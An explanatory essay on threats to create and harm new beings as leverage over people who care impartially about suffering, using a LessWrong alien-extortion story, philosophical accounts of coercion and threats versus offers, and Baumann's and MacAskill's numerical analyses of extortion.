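# Threats to create new victims: how caring about everyone gives a threatener leverage

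## Threats, targets and victims: the basic terms

A threat is a commitment to do something that another party disvalues unless that party meets a demand. Most threats endanger something the other party has, such as money, territory, body or family. People who care about suffering wherever it occurs can also be threatened by someone who has no access to any of these things but can create new beings and make them suffer. This is called a threat by creation. Its victims do not exist when the threatener makes the threat, and would be created only to carry it out.

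TimFreeman's short science fiction story *The Aliens have Landed!* (2011), posted on the discussion forum LessWrong, contains most of the parts of the problem. An assistant called Fred tells General Thud that aliens have arrived and humanity must surrender. The invaders are 2,376 black spheres, each two inches across and so flimsy that one crumbles in Thud's hand. They have no weapons and only compute. Some years earlier, a few people copied their brain states into a computer and put the files on the internet. The aliens picked up the data with radio telescopes, and the spheres now run a trillion copies of these people and torture them. The torture will go on until humanity has built death camps and marched all of its citizens into them.

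Fred doesn't doubt the facts, since human analysts have studied the spheres and the engineering diagrams that came with them. Smashing the spheres won't help, because the aliens promise to make two more in the outer Solar System for each one lost. Fred concludes that surrender is better, since there would be a hundred tortured copies for each of the ten billion citizens, and torture is much worse than death. Thud fires him, closes the curtains and tries to get back to sleep.

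The aliens are the threatener. The target is the party whose behaviour the threatener wants to change, here humanity, or in practice the general who would have to give the order. The demand is the death camps. The victims are the copies, who suffer if the target refuses and cannot comply on anyone's behalf. People often don't distinguish target from victim in everyday speech, because in a mugging they are the same person, but in the story the target and the victims have never met.

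A target's holdings are whatever it owns or controls, including its own body. The spheres leave Thud's holdings unchanged. The bargain is therefore odd, because the aliens demand everything humanity has, even every human life, but humanity would put none of it at risk by refusing.

Instead of weapons, the aliens have leverage. Leverage is the loss a threatener can impose on the target, judged by the target's own values, relative to what the threatener gives up to impose it. The aliens give up almost nothing, since the spheres just sit there turning sunlight into heat, as Fred later complains to his analyst. They have enormous leverage against Fred and none against Thud. By this definition, leverage doesn't require suffering. A reader commenting on the story imagined somebody with a strong preference against heaps containing a non-prime number of pebbles. Aliens could extort that person by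 piling up such heaps on their home planet and sending pictures.

The copies live in computers, but the threat would have the same structure if the aliens had grown clones from human DNA, a case another commenter asked about. The copies already exist when the ultimatum reaches Thud, so strictly speaking the aliens are threatening to continue. This matters less than it seems to, because they made the copies for this purpose and could make more.

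### Whose suffering matters to whom

Thud and Fred agree about what is happening inside the spheres. Fred's analyst, Michael, assumes that Thud also knows about the torture and asks whether Thud has nightmares too. Fred answers that Thud doesn't seem to care.

A self-regarding agent has preferences only about its own person, experiences and holdings. An other-regarding agent also has preferences about how others fare, for their own sake. An exchange in the comments illustrates why "for their own sake" matters. One reader held that the sane reason to care about people in China is that one can travel there and back, so events there may some day affect one's own life. Another replied with the case of a paraplegic who cannot travel and knows he will die in two weeks. If he presses a button, he gets one dollar now, and a billion people in China will die horribly shortly after his own death. The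 first reader's account gives him no reason to refuse. If he refuses anyway, he has a preference about what happens to those people that doesn't depend on any effect on himself, so he is other-regarding.

Impartial values are other-regarding values that give equal suffering equal weight, whoever and wherever the sufferer is. Many other-regarding people are not impartial. A father who would give up his house for his daughter but only a few coins for a stranger cares about both, but not equally. Fred's calculation is impartial because he gives the suffering of a copy in an alien machine the same weight as a fellow citizen's and decides by comparing the totals. He must also believe that the copies really suffer, which doesn't follow from impartiality.

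Thud is a less clear example. The story establishes only that he does not care about the copies. One commenter pointed out that his job as a general is to protect the people of Earth, so he may well care about them, and a threat to use death rays on a foreign city might have moved him to act. In what follows he stands for the self-regarding agent, although a man who cared only about his fellow citizens would also have gone back to bed.

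Definitions of a threat differ on whether the aliens threaten Fred, since they will never touch him. The philosopher Scott Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, counts something as a threat when the threatener communicates that he will act to harm the interests of the threatened party. By this definition, the aliens threaten Fred only if the pain of strangers harms his interests, which is hard to maintain if "interests" means his own welfare. White (2017), in *On the Moral Objection to Coercion*, uses a broader definition, in which the threatener says he will harm the recipient or, more generally, bring about something the recipient does not want. Two of White's examples fit only the broader definition. In one, an author tries to get a date by threatening to destroy the only copy of his own manuscript, knowing that the other person would hate to see him ruin his career. In the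 other, someone tries to keep a friend from adultery by threatening to cheat on her own spouse, of whom the friend is very fond. In both cases the threatener relies entirely on the target's concern for somebody else, so a definition that excludes them would also exclude the case of the spheres.

The account of coercion from which most later philosophers start, Robert Nozick's essay of 1969, is wide in the same way. In the simplified version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in its entry on coercion, one party coerces another if and only if six conditions hold:

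1. The coercer aims to keep the other party from doing some action.
2. He communicates a claim to that party.
3. The claim indicates that, if the party does the action, he will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less desirable to that party than not doing it.
4. The party finds the claim credible.
5. The party does not do the action.
6. Part of the party's reason is to make the consequence less likely.

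Here the action is refusing to build the camps. The third condition depends only on how desirable refusal is to the person who hears the claim, whoever gets hurt. The torture makes refusal far worse for Fred but changes nothing for Thud, so the aliens' attempt to coerce Thud fails this condition even though he believes every word. Since humanity never complies, the fifth and sixth conditions fail as well, and on Nozick's account the aliens have coerced nobody. They have still made a threat, because the word covers the attempt whether or not the target gives way.

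### Telling a threat from an offer

A threat has the form "I will do this if and only if you do that", and so does every ordinary sale. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. To tell threats from offers, philosophers usually take the outcome the recipient likes less and compare it with a baseline, which is how things would stand for the recipient without the proposal. A passer-by who keeps her purse and gets hurt is worse off than passers-by normally are, so the robber has made a threat. A customer who does not pay for a holiday and gets no holiday is as well off as she was before, so the travel agent has made an offer.

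The comment thread under the story has a better example. A man goes next door to complain about loud music. In the first version, the neighbour apologises and says he loves his music loud, but will turn it down for ten dollars. In the second, the neighbour says he plays it loud so that people will pay him ten dollars to stop. This example is better because the man has the same choice in both versions, between putting up with the noise and paying ten dollars for silence. The commenter who devised it proposed asking what would have happened if no deal had been possible. The first neighbour would have played his music anyway, while the second would have had no reason to. The commenter was correcting a simpler rule, that a trade gives someone a benefit and extortion merely spares him a harm. That rule cannot be right, since both neighbours are selling relief from a nuisance.

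Hillel Steiner's 1975 test, which *Coercive Offers* sets out in order to criticise, expresses the same idea in symbols. Let *a* be how desirable it is for the recipient to comply, *b* how desirable it is to refuse, and *n* how desirable things would have been without the proposal. The proposal is an offer if *a* > *b* = *n*, and a threat if *n* > *a* > *b*. If *a* > *n* > *b*, it is a mixture, known in the literature as a "throffer". Suppose an evening of noise is as bad for the man next door as losing thirty dollars. In the music lover's proposal, *a* is −10 and both *b* and *n* are −30, so it is an offer. In the extortionist's, *a* and *b* are the same but *n* is 0, so it is a threat.

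In this report, then, the baseline is what would have happened had no demand been possible. Without the prospect of a surrender there would have been no copies and no torture, so Fred prefers the baseline to complying, and complying to refusing (*n* > *a* > *b*), which is the pattern of a threat. This is so even though the copies are already in agony when he hears of the ultimatum, and the aliens could describe themselves as offering relief in return for surrender. The second neighbour, whose speakers are already on, could say the same. For Thud, refusing leaves him where he would have been anyway and complying would mean his death, so *b* = *n* > *a*. Steiner's scheme has no name for this pattern. *Coercive Offers* objects to the scheme on this ground, arguing that a proposal may be an offer even though the recipient would rather refuse it. By Thud's values, the ultimatum is a very bad offer.

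The difference matters because of how other people respond to a payment. Extortion and bargaining can have the same basic payoffs, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes, but giving in to extortion encourages others to try it, whereas a successful bargain encourages others to trade. A man who pays the music lover gets a quiet evening, but if he pays the other neighbour, more people on the street may start drumming so that he will pay them too.

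Philosophers disagree about whether this is the right baseline. Nozick's phrase was the "normal or natural or expected course of events", and "expected" can mean what people predict or what they may rightly demand. In his own example, the two meanings give different results. A slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason connected with anything the slave does, and one day offers to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick used whichever course of events the recipient prefers, which for the slave is the one without beatings. Kiener's *Coercion* reports the main objections: Joel Feinberg rejected Nozick's understanding of the two baselines, and Daniel Lyons objected to letting the recipient's preference choose between them. Michael Gorr, by contrast, wanted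 preference to decide in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describes a problem with that view. If Jones disapproves of Smith's television watching, and Smith proposes to change his habits for a fee, Gorr has to say that Smith is coercing Jones, and he would have to say the same of the innocent music lover.

The no-demand baseline also has problems. It classes the slave owner's proposal as an offer because the beatings would have continued without it, and that is hard to accept as a description of what the slave suffers. It also classes some blameless acts as threats. One commenter described a flatmate who has always done all the housework and announces that she will stop unless the other does half. She would have carried on cleaning if she hadn't made the demand, so by this test she is making a threat, though most people would approve of it. Judging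 when a proposal wrongs its recipient therefore also requires a moral baseline, and Alan Wertheimer held that different questions about coercion call for different baselines.

For threats by creation, the no-demand baseline is still the useful one because it picks out harm that somebody produces in the hope of payment. Under this baseline, aliens who tortured copies for amusement and then demanded payment to stop would not count as threateners. The torture would be just as terrible for the copies, and Fred would have as much reason to want it to end, but his concern would not have caused the aliens to create the copies.

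In the story, Fred tells Michael that he would rather the aliens couldn't manipulate him, and at the end Michael hands him a written procedure for changing his preferences. Several commenters objected that Fred's problem was his readiness to give in, since he could care about every copy and still refuse. They were right that caring and giving in are separate, but Fred's caring gives the aliens a reason to threaten him, and that incentive is the subject of the claim examined here. Anyone who is able to make someone suffer can influence Fred, whereas a threatener who wants to influence Thud has to get hold of something that belongs to Thud.

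## Three kinds of victim: the target, an existing third party, and a being made for the purpose

Suppose a man wants a thousand dollars from a woman. He can threaten to break her arm or burn down her garage if she doesn't pay. He can threaten to kill a stranger he has locked in his cellar. Or he can threaten to create a new being and make it suffer. He makes the same demand of her each time, but the victim is the target herself in the first case, an existing third party in the second, and in the third a being that would exist only because she refused.

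A threat to harm an existing third party to influence the target is a hostage threat, even if nobody is held captive. This includes a threat to the target's own child, because the child is a separate person and not the target's property, even if the target would rather lose everything she owns than see the child harmed.

Only a threat to his own arm or garage would move someone like General Thud. The three threats also differ in how well the person warned can guard against them. Anderson observes that a threat to pick someone's pocket more or less defeats itself, because she will now keep a hand on her wallet. A threat to the woman's garage likewise warns the person best placed to guard it, but she may not know where the cellar is if the threat is to the stranger held there.

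### Moral coercion

*Moral Coercion* (Bazargan 2014) gives the fullest account of threats that work through the target's concern for third parties. It starts with two cases. In HOSTAGE, a villain holds fifty innocent people and will kill them unless a bystander kills one other innocent person, against whom the villain has a grudge. If the bystander does it, the fifty go free. In SHIELD, the villain means to kill her enemy herself. She knows an armed bystander will shoot her if she tries, so she grabs three children as cover. The bystander can stop her only by shooting through the children. If he holds his fire, the enemy dies and the children go free.

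Both cases involve what Bazargan calls moral coercion. The villain deliberately makes the bystander choose between two harms to different third parties, one of them worse from an impartial standpoint. Choosing a harm can mean committing it, enabling someone else to commit it, or allowing it. The villain makes it impossible to prevent both, so that the bystander has a moral reason to choose the lesser harm, which is the one the villain wants.

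HOSTAGE is an example of active moral coercion because the villain makes a conditional threat, in which what she does to the fifty depends on what the bystander does. SHIELD is passive because the villain demands nothing and has only made it impossible for the bystander to save everyone. Bazargan's other passive example, ALLEY, is clearer. A villain on a roof throws a bomb towards thirty children trapped at the end of an alley. She guesses that a passer-by will grab it and throw it in the only direction that saves the children, towards the person she wants dead. This is passive because nothing she does after throwing the bomb depends on his choice.

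Only active coercion involves a threat in the sense used here. A coercer could also use created victims passively, by starting a machine that makes and torments them. Only the target could stop the machine, and doing so would require a sacrifice that happens to suit the coercer.

Demands for money fit the definition less well. If a villain threatens to kill an innocent person unless the target hands over a thousand dollars, paying wrongs no third party. Bazargan calls this "partial" moral coercion and does not examine it separately, but expects the account to have implications for it. Most imaginable threats to create a victim would be partial in this way. The aliens' ultimatum to Thud is closer to HOSTAGE, because they want him to send ten billion other people to their deaths.

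A kidnapped child is a borderline case of moral coercion. Suppose the kidnapper will kill the child unless the mother robs a bank. She has moral reasons to save her child, but she probably acts instead from what the philosopher C. D. Broad called self-referential altruism, a concern for particular people because they are one's own. Bazargan's account doesn't settle whether this is moral coercion, and Bazargan thinks it shouldn't, because the line between moral and other practical reasons is blurry.

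According to Bazargan, all coercion turns the target's aims against themselves. A blackmailer can coerce an adulterer only because the adulterer wants to keep his affair secret. Bazargan calls this "hacking" a person's aims. It puts the person in a situation where he would achieve his aim better if he didn't have it. In HOSTAGE, the hacked aim is the bystander's commitment to preventing the worse outcome. If the bystander hadn't cared about strangers, and the villain had known this, she would have had no reason to threaten the fifty.

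Moral coercion wrongs the target in two further ways. The villain relies on him to respect a norm that she is breaking, which is unfair in the same way as free-riding. She may also leave him no permissible way to refuse. A man who would rather take a beating than give a robber his wallet is entitled to refuse, however foolish that choice is, but someone with decisive moral reasons to comply is not.

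Bazargan concedes that the tactic fails against some moral people, such as absolutist deontologists, who believe that one must never commit certain harms, however much good would come of it. Bazargan says that an absolutist would not comply in HOSTAGE, ALLEY or SHIELD. This is right for HOSTAGE and ALLEY, where complying means killing somebody. It looks like a mistake about SHIELD, where the villain wants the bystander to hold his fire, because a person who may never kill an innocent child will hold his fire. A rule against killing also doesn't stop anybody from paying a thousand dollars. An absolutist who has some reason to prevent suffering is therefore open to a threat to create a victim, if the demand is harmless enough.

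### Who is responsible for the harm

Bazargan holds the coercer more responsible than the target because the coercer could have spared everyone, while the target could only decide who would be harmed. If the target gives in, the person he harms should seek compensation from the coercer first. If she can save her life by killing either of them, she should kill the coercer.

However, coercion doesn't in itself excuse the target. Bazargan compares ALLEY with a case in which the bomb is left over from an old war and rolls off the roof by accident. In both cases, the passer-by throws the bomb at the same person for the same reason. It would be strange to think him less responsible in ALLEY because somebody out of sight had planned it. His lack of options reduces his responsibility, but he has the same options in both cases.

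The passer-by's liability can still differ. A person is liable to harm when he has forfeited his right against it, and here the harm is what the victim may do to him in self-defence or take from him in compensation. In ALLEY, the victim must defend herself against the villain, or take compensation from him, if she can. If she can't reach the villain, she may turn to the passer-by, even though he was morally obliged to do what he did.

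This condition matters when the threatener is far away. Humanity cannot reach the aliens, so on Bazargan's account, Thud's fellow citizens could have defended themselves against him if he had ordered the camps, even if Fred's arithmetic was right. When Thud refuses, he allows a harm that the aliens commit. Bazargan says that a target who allows a harm is clearly less responsible than the coercer who commits it, but no less responsible than if he had allowed the same harm in a dilemma that arose by accident. He is discussing the lesser harm, but his reasoning seems to apply equally to the greater one.

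Bazargan also thinks the target may refuse in some cases. If complying means doing the harm himself, the target should count that harm as heavily as an intentional killing, because the coercer intends it. He also has a limited prerogative not to let others use him, which can justify refusing when the two harms are close in size. In the story, Fred judges that they differ greatly.

### What changes when the victim does not yet exist

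Suppose the villain in HOSTAGE has an empty building instead of hostages, and she threatens to create fifty beings in it and torture them unless the bystander does as she asks.

A threatener who would create her victims doesn't have to capture anyone. Capturing fifty people is dangerous, since they may fight back or be missed, and it is a serious crime even before she makes a demand. She can instead prepare the building quietly with her own materials. In Bazargan's view, she wrongs hostages as soon as she endangers them for a wrongful end, however unlikely she is to kill them. The empty building has nobody in it to endanger, so by making the threat she wrongs only the bystander, unless a being can be wronged before it exists. That depends on whether uncreated beings count morally at all.

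A being made for the purpose of a threat has nobody already protecting it. Hostages have families and governments that look for them, negotiate and sometimes send soldiers, but a new being has no relatives to report it missing and no state that regards it as a citizen. This makes things easier for the villain, but it also limits whom she can threaten. Kidnappers usually demand ransom from people attached to the victim, whereas she needs a target who minds the suffering of a complete stranger. Self-referential altruism, which is concern for people connected to oneself, is not enough. The copies in the spheres are a partial exception, since they are copies of real people whose relatives might well feel attached to them.

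A threatener who creates her victims is limited only by materials, energy and time, not by how many people already exist. Bazargan's coercers threaten a dozen people in a bank, thirty children in an alley and fifty hostages, and each coercer had to find that many people. The aliens' copies, by contrast, could far outnumber humanity. A threatener who creates victims can also replace them. The villain with the empty building can carry out her threat and then make the same threat again, whereas a hostage-taker who kills her hostages has nothing left to bargain with.

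A threatener who creates her victims can also do so anywhere she can take her materials, including places nobody else can reach. Hostages start out where people live, so she would have to move them past other people to hide them.

Finally, nobody can be rescued before the villain creates her victims. Police can surround a bank, and the hostages may escape while negotiations continue. When the victims don't exist yet, others can only stop the villain from creating them, for example by seizing her equipment or, if the victims would be digital, by inspecting computers. On the other hand, nobody is suffering while the bystander decides. If he complies in HOSTAGE, he saves fifty people who go home to their families, whereas here he can at best keep the victims from being created, which leaves things as they were before the threat.

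### Three hard cases

People who will live in the next century don't exist yet either. In *The threat of intergenerational extortion*, Gardiner (2017) argues that extortion is a real danger between generations and that some climate policy proposals already amount to it. He criticises the philosopher John Broome's proal of "efficiency without sacrifice", under which people alive today would cut their emissions and compensate themselves by leaving later generations less of other kinds of wealth. Later generations would still be better off than with unchecked climate change. Gardiner compares the reasoning to the Mafia's, because the people doing the damage would be paid to do less of it.

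Nobody can make a demand of people who haven't been born. Gardiner notes that such a deal could win over only people alive now who care seriously about future people. They are the nearest thing to a target, and later generations are the victims. He expects the objection that one can't extort anything from people who don't exist. He answers that it may be enough for the reasoning to be so close to an extortionist's that people living now have grounds to recoil from it.

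This is not a threat by the no-demand baseline, because people burn fuel for heat and transport and would do so even if nobody could compensate them for stopping. They resemble the neighbour who plays loud music because he likes it. Gardiner would not accept that defence, because he doubts that extortion requires an intention to extort or that the extortionist must have created the danger.

An invented case avoids this dispute. A government buries poison in a container built to leak in two hundred years, and offers to disarm it if a neighbouring state pays. Apart from the delay, this is a hostage threat, even though the victims don't exist yet and the government has captured nobody. The government hasn't created the victims and cannot decide how many there will be. They will be born whether or not the neighbour pays (leaving aside that large policies affect who is born), and payment would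 give them better lives. The neighbour can also start protecting them now by digging up the container.

A threat by creation doesn't need advanced technology, since a threatener could breed animals to mistreat. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives an example in which Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Whatever he decides, he will probably think the world worse than if Alice had never been around. The example doesn't specify where the animals come from. Alice is making a hostage threat if she already has them, and a threat by creation if she would breed them for the purpose.

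Breeding gives her fewer advantages than the aliens had. She must obtain some animals, then feed the offspring and wait for them to grow. She needs land, which inspectors can visit, and in many countries she would break cruelty laws. Her purpose still separates her from an ordinary farmer. The land animals slaughtered in factory farms, over 70 billion by Forethought's figure, were raised to be sold as meat. A farmer who offers to close a shed for a fee is in the position of the music lover. If he then builds another shed because the fee was good, he has started making victims for payment.

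Some threateners already have the victim before they make any demand. *Saving Toby* (Sachs 2006) discusses a website that showed pictures of a pet rabbit, Toby, and said its owner would butcher and eat him on 30 June 2005 unless readers sent $50,000. Toby already existed, so this was a hostage threat. The owner didn't have to take Toby from anyone, and the law gave the rabbit little protection, because extortion statutes generally don't prohibit threats to destroy one's own property. Sachs argues that the owner committed himself to killing Toby only because he hoped somebody would pay him not to, which also makes this a threat by the no-demand baseline.

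The aliens went further and also made their victims for the purpose. They gave up one advantage by doing this before sending the ultimatum, because there was then somebody to rescue. They kept the others, including the ability to replace any victims they lost, so they were in effect holding hostages with an unlimited reserve. Any threatener who creates a few victims as a demonstration and promises more is doing the same.

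### Differences of kind and of degree

These cases suggest that four of the five differences are matters of degree. Toby's owner didn't capture anyone, and the law hardly protected the rabbit from him. Kidnappers hide people in places that no police force can reach. The number of victims looks more like a difference of kind, since a threatener who can create victims isn't limited by the existing population. But she still has a limit, and for Alice, with her breeding animals, it may be well below the number of animals already alive.

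Nobody can rescue a being that doesn't exist yet, and this is a difference in kind from threats against existing victims. But it lasts only until the threatener creates somebody, and it also holds for a while in the poison case, where the people at risk haven't been born. The impossibility of rescue therefore doesn't separate threats by creation from all other cases.

Victims made for the purpose differ from the others because they would not exist without the threat. The fifty hostages had lives before the villain took them, and the people near the buried poison will have lives whatever the government does. If threats never worked, all of these people would be safer, but the beings in the empty building, the animals Alice would breed and the copies in the spheres would not exist. That is true even of copies the aliens have already made, so it matters more that a victim was made for the purpose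 than that it doesn't exist yet.

The differences of degree still largely determine how much a threatener can demand. If the aliens could have tortured only fifty copies, Fred should have refused by his own arithmetic.

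## Why caring about beings anywhere gives a threatener leverage

Fred weighed a trillion tortured copies against ten billion citizens. The argument behind his reasoning doesn't depend on those numbers, or on aliens:

1. The target disvalues suffering wherever it occurs.
2. The threatener can cause suffering with its own resources alone.
3. The target would rather meet the demand than let that suffering happen.
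4. So the threatener has leverage over the target without access to the target's holdings.

Premises 1 and 2 alone give a threatener some leverage wherever suffering is easy to cause. Premise 3 determines whether that leverage works for a particular demand. If the aliens had asked for a ton of cobalt, many people who would never build a death camp would have sent it. The argument doesn't apply to General Thud because premise 1 is false of him.

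Alice's threat to mistreat animals in the Forethought essay has this form. She needs to know only that Bob cares about the animals and has something she wants, not where he keeps his money. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, who wrote the essay, add that she could use whatever she extorts for things Bob doesn't value at all. They are otherwise fairly hopeful about bargaining between people with different moral views. In one of their examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about littering, so he starts to recycle, she stops dropping litter, and both think the world has improved. Trades like this work best when one party can, with little effort, do something that matters a great deal to the other. Alice is also in that position, so she could accept payment from Bob to treat some animals better than she otherwise would, or extort payment by threatening to treat them worse.

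In a footnote in *Better Futures*, the series that contains the essay, MacAskill (2025) considers other threats Alice might make. She could destroy something Bob values, stop doing things he approves of, or decline to make something he would value and she could easily produce. MacAskill worries less about these threats because causing harm generally gives her more leverage for the same personal sacrifice. The no-demand baseline partly explains why. If Alice refuses to open an animal sanctuary that she never planned to open, Bob is no worse off than if she had made no demand, so she has only made him an offer. If she did want the sanctuary, she gives up something she wants by refusing to open it. She could instead threaten to destroy a sanctuary that Bob already loves, but she would need access to it.

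Caring about strangers also exposes a person to offers. A commenter on the story imagined aliens who are about to trade niobium for humanity's cobalt. The aliens reveal that they have billions of cloned humans working in asteroid mines, and offer to feed them ice cream if humanity sends the cobalt for free. Fred's concern for the clones gives the aliens some influence over him, but if he refuses, the clones are no worse off than before.

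### The argument in numbers

Tobias Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives a simple numerical example of extortion. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and their utility is linear in money, so every dollar matters equally to them. Alice can pay $500 to press a button that wipes out everything Bob has, and she threatens to do so unless he sends her $1,000.

Baumann's rule of thumb is that extortion works well only if three ratios are all favourable to the threatener:

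- What she gains if the target pays, divided by what she loses by carrying out the threat, should be above 1. Here it is 1,000 to 500, or 2.
- What the target loses by paying, divided by the further loss from refusing, should be below 1. Bob loses $1,000 by paying and another $9,000 if he refuses and she presses the button, so the ratio is about 0.11.
- The harm to the target, divided by the cost to the threatener, should be above 1. Baumann calls this the threat ratio, and here it is 10,000 to 500, or 20.

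If pressing the button cost Alice $5,000, she would stand to lose five times what she could gain, and the threat would be much less plausible. If it cost her all her own money, she would hurt herself as badly as she would hurt Bob. These are heuristics, and Baumann doesn't derive them from a theory of how rational agents respond to threats.

Without the button, Alice can't touch Bob's money, but she can create suffering at a cost of $5 per being-year (one being suffering for one year). Bob would pay $1,000 to prevent one being-year. Both figures are invented for easy arithmetic. Alice's $500 now buys 100 being-years, a loss that Bob values at $100,000, or ten times all he owns, whereas he would lose nothing if he were self-regarding.

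| | Button | Created suffering, impartial Bob | Created suffering, self-regarding Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's gain if Bob pays | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Alice's cost if she carries out the threat | $500 | $500 | $500 |
| Bob's loss if he pays | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Bob's loss if she carries out the threat | $10,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Threat ratio | 20 | 200 | 0 |

We can check these numbers against the conditions for extortion listed in an Alignment Forum post, *extortion and trade negotiations*. Surrender must be the best outcome for the extorter and must leave the victim worse off than the default. Carrying out the threat must be worse than the default for both. The version with created suffering meets every condition if Bob is impartial, but not if he is self-regarding, because he is then exactly as well off after Alice carries out her threat as he was before she made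 it.

Suppose Alice always carries out her threat when Bob refuses, and let *p* be the chance that he pays. Her expected gain is $1,000*p* and her expected loss is $500(1 − *p*), so the threat is worth making when *p* is above one third. This threshold is the same for the button and for created suffering, because Alice's gains and costs are the same in both, but Bob's chance of paying differs. An impartial Bob has more reason to pay to prevent the suffering than he had when only his money was at stake, but a self-regarding Bob has none, so Alice should expect to lose her $500 if she threatens him.

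### How much Bob can lose and how much Alice can get

A target that cares only about itself can lose only what it has, including its body. Most people would give up a great deal of money to avoid injury, but each person has only one body. In the button example, Bob can lose at most $10,000, however much Alice is willing to spend.

An impartial target's possible loss depends on how much money the threatener has. If Alice has *M* dollars, a being-year costs her *k* dollars to create, and Bob would pay *v* dollars to prevent it, she can threaten him with a loss of *vM*/*k*. If she spent all $10,000 she has, she could create 2,000 being-years, which Bob would count as a loss of $2 million. This loss doesn't depend on Bob's own wealth, so he can't reduce it by hiding his money or owning less.

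However, Alice can get at most $10,000 from Bob in either version. The figures of $2 million and $100,000 measure how much he minds the suffering, at the rate he would pay to prevent a small amount of it. The larger loss from refusing means she can reasonably hope for more of that $10,000. Baumann points out that demanding $9,000 with the button would make little sense, because paying would be almost as bad for Bob as refusing. When she threatens to create suffering, she can demand all $10,000. Bob would lose $10,000 by paying, and $90,000 more by refusing than by paying. The ratio of those two amounts is about 0.11, the same as for the original demand of $1,000.

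Moorhouse and MacAskill have a similar outcome in mind when they warn that people with the right moral views could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carries out a threat. They think such people may also be less willing to threaten others, so the payments would mostly go one way. (What happens to the world when threateners do carry out their threats is a separate problem.)

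A target can also have a lot to lose but nothing a threatener wants. In another of Baumann's examples, Bob has a PhD instead of money, and Alice has a button that would annul the PhD and erase his memory of it. She can hurt him badly but has no reason to, since he can't give her the PhD. An impartial Bob with no money might be safe from Alice in the same way. He would not be safe from everyone, because a threatener might want him to do something instead of hand over money. Thud, for example, could have ordered the death camps without spending any of his own money.

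Baumann leaves open how large a threat an extortionist would choose if she could choose freely. A bigger threat gives the target more reason to pay but takes more resources to carry out, so he doubts that threats would grow without limit. The linear model gives a partial answer. Ten being-years would cost Alice $50 and be as bad for Bob as losing everything he owns. For a demand of $1,000, this puts Bob in the same position as the button did, at a tenth of the price, and the threat is worth making if his chance of paying is above one in twenty-one. Going up to a hundred being-years raises that threshold to one third. The increase is worthwhile for Alice only if it makes Bob much more likely to pay, or if she wants to demand nearly everything he has.

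Bob's values might themselves limit how much he can lose. Moorhouse and MacAskill distinguish moral views on which things can get worse without limit from views on which badness has a floor. Suppose additional suffering stops mattering to Bob once the loss reaches the equivalent of $50,000. That cap is still five times his holdings, and Alice can reach it for $250. A floor protects him from demands only if it caps his loss at a small amount, or if the world is already so bad in his view that it is close to the floor.

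### What Alice may do with her own resources

Under premise 2, Alice needs only her own resources to create suffering, so she wouldn't violate Bob's property rights as she would by destroying his money. MacAskill notes that threatening a criminal act is often itself a crime, so Bob could go to the police if Alice's plan would break a law against cruelty. If it wouldn't, he has to rely on the law of blackmail, which typically sets a high threshold for the harm to the person threatened. For example, MacAskill writes, Bob may lawfully ask Alice for money on the grounds that he will otherwise be sad, even if his sadness would distress her. He suspects it would be very difficult to draw an objective line that excludes threats aimed at people's values.

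Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, offers one possible line. He argues that a threat to do something lawful is unlawfully coercive, and should be, only when it is "contrived", meaning that the threatener would not have done the thing if no threat had been possible. This is close to the no-demand baseline. Alice's plan is contrived because she would have no reason to cause the suffering if Bob couldn't pay, whereas an ordinary farmer would raise his animals anyway. This is hard to prove, since Alice can always claim that she too would have raised the animals anyway.

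### Why a consistent altruist is harder to move

The example assumes that Bob would give $1,000 to prevent one being-year of suffering. That figure is strange for a thoroughly impartial Bob, unless suffering is expensive to prevent everywhere. If a charity can prevent a being-year of the same suffering for $10, Bob has no reason to pay anyone else a hundred times as much for the same result. Alice demands $1,000 to spare a hundred being-years, and the charity could prevent a hundred with the same money, so Bob would do just as well to refuse her and give the money to the charity.

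For a target like this, the threat ratio is the cost of preventing a being-year elsewhere divided by the cost of creating one. With the charity available, the ratio falls from 200 to 2.

A similar calculation applies if Bob would otherwise spend his money on creating happy lives. Suppose this also costs $5 per being-year, and he thinks a year of happiness is as good as a year of suffering is bad. The threat ratio is then 1, since Alice's $500 would do as much harm as his own $500 would do good, and he would be foolish to give her $1,000. But many people think suffering counts for more. In draft work on moral uncertainty, MacAskill personally estimates that bads like suffering should get about four to ten times the weight of goods like happiness. With those weights, Alice's $500 would do as much harm as $2,000 to $5,000 of Bob's spending would do good, so her $1,000 demand again looks worth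 paying. Moorhouse and MacAskill also raise the possibility that some bads are much cheaper to create than any good that would compensate for them, which would raise the ratio further.

A threatener therefore has leverage over a consistent altruist only if doing harm takes fewer resources than preventing it or outweighing it elsewhere. Many people find this likely, and it may well be true, but it is an empirical claim, and it is only assumed in premise 3.

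Few altruists are this consistent. Someone may ignore charity appeals for years and still be unable to bear a video of suffering that will stop if he pays. *Distance, awareness/consideration*, a review of research on charitable giving, describes how people find it harder to imagine situations far from their own experience, and so harder to empathise with those situations. A threatener can make distant suffering easier to imagine by showing a video. The aliens sent videos, and Fred had one on his phone. A person who responds to whatever suffering is in front of him is probably easier to extort than one who compares every payment with the best alternative.

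Bob should also consider what Alice will do with the money. At her prices, $1,000 buys 200 being-years, twice as many as she threatened to create. If she would spend it carrying out threats against other people, paying her could do more harm than refusing. Other people may also make such threats, since many can cause suffering with their own resources. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann discusses a "threat auction", in which several extortionists threaten the same person, each trying to outbid the others with a larger threat. He tentatively thinks this would not work very well for them. The target can't satisfy everyone, so a general policy of refusing becomes more attractive.

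Like the earlier objection that Fred could care about every copy and still refuse, these considerations count against premise 3, not premise 1. MacAskill also notes that some decision theories (theories of how an agent should choose given its values) may be more vulnerable to such threats than others. Premise 3 also assumes that Bob believes Alice's threat, even though carrying it out after he refuses would cost her $500 and gain her nothing.

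### Pebbles, families, flags and holy books

The argument doesn't depend on the bad thing being suffering. The reader who imagined a person with a preference against non-prime heaps of pebbles was making this point. If a heap costs Alice $5 to build and the pebble lover would pay $1,000 to prevent one, the numbers in the table stay the same. Any preference about what other people do with their own resources gives those people leverage if they can frustrate it cheaply.

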